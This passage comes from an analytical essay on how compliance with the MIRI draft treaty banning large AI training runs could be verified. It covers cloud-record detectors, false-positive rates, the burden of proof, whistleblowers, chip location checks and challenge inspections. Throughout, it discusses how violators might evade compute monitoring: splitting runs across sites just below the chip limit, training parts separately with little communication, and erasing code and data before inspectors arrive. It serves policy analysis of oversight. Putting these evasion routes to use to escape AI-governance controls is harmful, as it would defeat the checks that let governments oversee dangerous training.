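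Suppose the company with 340 weekly jobs had rented its chips, and the legal limit was the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP. At the same ratio, the threshold for a single job would be 10^22 FLOP, and each job would fall below it at 9 × 10^21. But each job ran at about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP per second, faster than the roughly 1.06 × 10^16 needed to reach 10^24 in three years, so the cloud company would classify all 340 as potentially training. If the jobs exchanged enough data, the cloud company would add them up to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and flag the customer.

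That is a success, but the same speed level would also flag many other people, including almost anyone who rented eleven H100s. Together, those chips have a theoretical speed above 1.06 × 10^16 operations per second. If the legal threshold were 10^26 operations, a customer would need to rent about 1,070 H100s to be flagged. Seferis and Fist wrote with that higher threshold in mind, and their method suits it much better than it suits a ban that begins at 10^24.

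Seferis and Fist concede that the method fails if the parts of a run barely communicate. A developer might train specialised parts of a model separately and combine them only at the end. Step 4 would then detect no exchange of data, so it would not add the simultaneous jobs together. They point out that nobody had shown such separate training to work for frontier models. They also argue that even a 1,000-fold cut in communication would leave a noticeable, regular pattern at that scale.

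The method has other gaps. It adds up each customer's jobs, so it depends on identity checks to reveal that ten apparently separate customers are the same developer. It also doesn't cover chips that a developer owns and keeps in an office, the case that worried MIRI.

The assumption about time may not hold under a treaty either. Seferis and Fist regard a run of three years or more as effectively safe because the rest of the field will have moved on by then. Rahman calculates the longest run worth starting as one divided by the combined yearly growth rates of hardware, software and spending. This gives about four and a half months at today's rates, and about two years at the much slower rates Rahman assumes under the MIRI agreement. So the more a treaty slows the field, the longer a violator's training run can be and still be worth starting.

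Seferis and Fist show that, under their assumptions, a detector could work if cloud companies collected and shared the right records. They report no field trial and have not measured how many split runs the detector would miss or how many honest customers it would flag.

### Nine violators among 509 suspects

A hypothetical example shows why the second measurement matters. Suppose a country has 10,000 honest operators of AI chips and 10 who secretly take part in banned training. A detector catches 90 per cent of the violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest operators, which would be a good result for a new method.

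The detector flags 9 violators and 500 honest operators, so fewer than 2 per cent of the 509 suspects have done anything wrong. It would still flag 500 operators if nobody in the country were cheating.

The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. At that rate, inspectors would need about 25 years to visit every suspect. If they chose 20 suspects at random, they would have about a 30 per cent chance of including at least one violator.

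A second test that was as accurate as the first, with unrelated mistakes, would clear all but 25 of the 500 honest operators and still flag about 8 of the 9 violators. Inspectors could visit all 33 in under two years, and about one visit in four would find a violation. But the two tests' mistakes may well be related. For example, a film studio that sends large files between its offices all night could look suspicious in both its power use and its network traffic.

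Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed violations, and they expect each false alarm to impose little burden because only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. That is reasonable for a threshold of 10^26, but not for a limit of 16 chips, which applies to universities, hospitals and film studios that have far fewer lawyers than those companies.

### Who has to explain

Suppose inspectors visit one of the suspected sites and find 15 H100s, heavy network traffic to unknown addresses and no customers. If the inspectors have to prove that the site belongs to a banned run, the owner can deny it and wait, but a denial is not enough if the owner has to justify the arrangement.

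The MIRI draft already puts the burden of proof on operators in some places. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval in advance. Under Article VII, if the technical body cannot verify what the chips in a declared facility are doing, the operator must switch them off, even if nobody has shown that the operator did anything wrong.

The draft has no such rule for sites below the 16-chip limit. Article V lets them stay outside the monitored facilities as long as their owners do not network them into a larger cluster or use them for banned training. It does not specify who must prove this. The burden is therefore clearest where inspectors can already see the chips, and least clear where an owner can most easily deny everything. Negotiators could add a sentence such as:

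> An operator whose equipment, traffic or records do not fit the declared use shall explain the difference, and the technical body may suspend use of the chips until the operator does.

The film studio could show its contracts and the finished scenes, and an inspector could check that rendering them would take about as much computing as the chips had done. A developer hiding part of a training run would have to invent clients, invoices and hours of film. Forging all this is possible, especially for a government, but takes far more work than denying that the chips were used for training.

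Using several sites should not be enough to trigger the duty, since developers also do this to find enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues expect the practice to spread, so an arrangement that looks unusual today may be standard in a few years. A better trigger would be 15 chips at each of 20 sites, with every site just below the limit.

Reversing the burden of proof also hurts honest people who keep poor records. A university laboratory might be unable to show what its chips were doing last March because nobody wrote it down. Many of the Americans investigated for splitting bank deposits had earned the money legally, and a duty to justify unusual computing could produce similar cases. Suspending the use of some chips is a tolerable penalty for a missing explanation, but a criminal court should still require proof that the operator took part in a banned run or meant to evade the rules before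 sending anyone to prison.

### Witnesses and records

Evidence of intent often comes from colleagues and documents. An email with instructions for engineers to keep every job below 10^22 FLOP would be strong evidence of evasion. A project plan could show whether a team wanted a medical assistant or a system that could take over AI research.

Under Article X of the MIRI draft, employees, contractors, suppliers and officials can report violations confidentially, and anonymously if they wish. Confidentiality agreements cannot stop them, and member states must offer them and their families asylum or similar protection. Scher and colleagues mention paying informants but leave it out of the draft because other governments might see it as paying their citizens to defect. Rahman is keener on payment and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of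 the resulting penalty. A bill to do the same for illegal exports of AI chips has passed the US Senate.

The chance that an insider reports a secret training run depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each person involved has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project, independently of the others. Somebody would almost certainly report a project involving 500 people, but with four people the chance is only about 4 per cent. In its April post, MIRI describes a secret network of tens of thousands of sites, each with visiting technicians, and reasonably concludes that somebody would talk. The two-site violation in Rahman's report might need only a handful of people. Technicians also may not know what they are installing, since 15 chips in an office look the same whatever they are for.

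Informants, such as the defector who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, have often been important in arms control. *Governing dual-use technologies* gives the example of Iran, where an opposition group revealed secret nuclear work in 2002. International inspectors learned from the tip where to look, then found for themselves that Iran had broken its obligations, so they did not have to rely on the group's word.

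Records of chip purchases could connect sites whose owners deny knowing one another. If one buyer paid for the chips at 20 addresses, it would need to explain why. Rahman also describes chips whose approximate location could be verified. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded message, and the chip returns a reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them. Existing chips lack this function, and many could not have it added later, so for years the method would not cover many older chips.

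Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by the burden on everyone else:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
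| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, and Rahman recommends only the last four. None is rated above medium against a state, which is a problem for a treaty meant mainly to reassure the United States and China about each other.

Inspectors checking the draft's limits on research may have no equipment to count. The draft suggests interviewing AI researchers, tracking their jobs and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, so governments could follow many of them. If several specialists in training large models all left for a company that claimed to make accounting software, an inspector would have reason to ask why. But in a talk about an earlier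 version of the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said that verifying a research ban "looks pretty hard" and called it one of the plan's weak points.

### Challenge inspections and secrets

The MIRI draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but changes who can block them. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against it. Under the MIRI draft, an inspection requires credible information and the agreement of both the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

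Once both agree, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. This should make it hard to remove the chips, but an owner could erase the code, data and messages in much less than a day. The inspectors might then find the hardware but no evidence of what it was for.

Even so, Rahman thinks that evidence from one site could expose the rest of a network. Training with newer methods can continue after some sites are lost, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time. But the draft allows only 20 inspections a year, and a network of 34 sites in one country would need 34 if each site counted separately.

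All of this reduces operators' privacy, since training data can include medical records, bank details and trade secrets. The MIRI draft requires supervised access and a log of who has looked at what, and it forbids inspectors from taking data out of the training facility. But the technical body must pass everything it receives or generates to the US and Chinese governments, and a French or Indian company might reasonably worry about what its competitors in those countries would learn. *Governing dual-use technologies* attributes the American rejection of a verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention partly to a similar concern about companies' proprietary information.

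Some of the technical proposals would reduce the problem. One paper in MIRI's summary describes a device that sits on a data centre's cables and makes a short digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. Auditors keep the fingerprints, which do not reveal the data. If they later become suspicious, they can ask the owner for the original data and check that it matches the fingerprints. An owner who had erased the data would be unable to comply. Another paper proposes automated reviews that would refer a case to a human only when necessary.

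These methods protect secrets best when inspectors are checking whether a declared facility did the work it declared. Power and traffic readings reveal almost nothing confidential, but they also reveal little about why someone trained a model. To learn the motive, inspectors would usually have to read the developer's code, data and messages, or question the people who wrote them.
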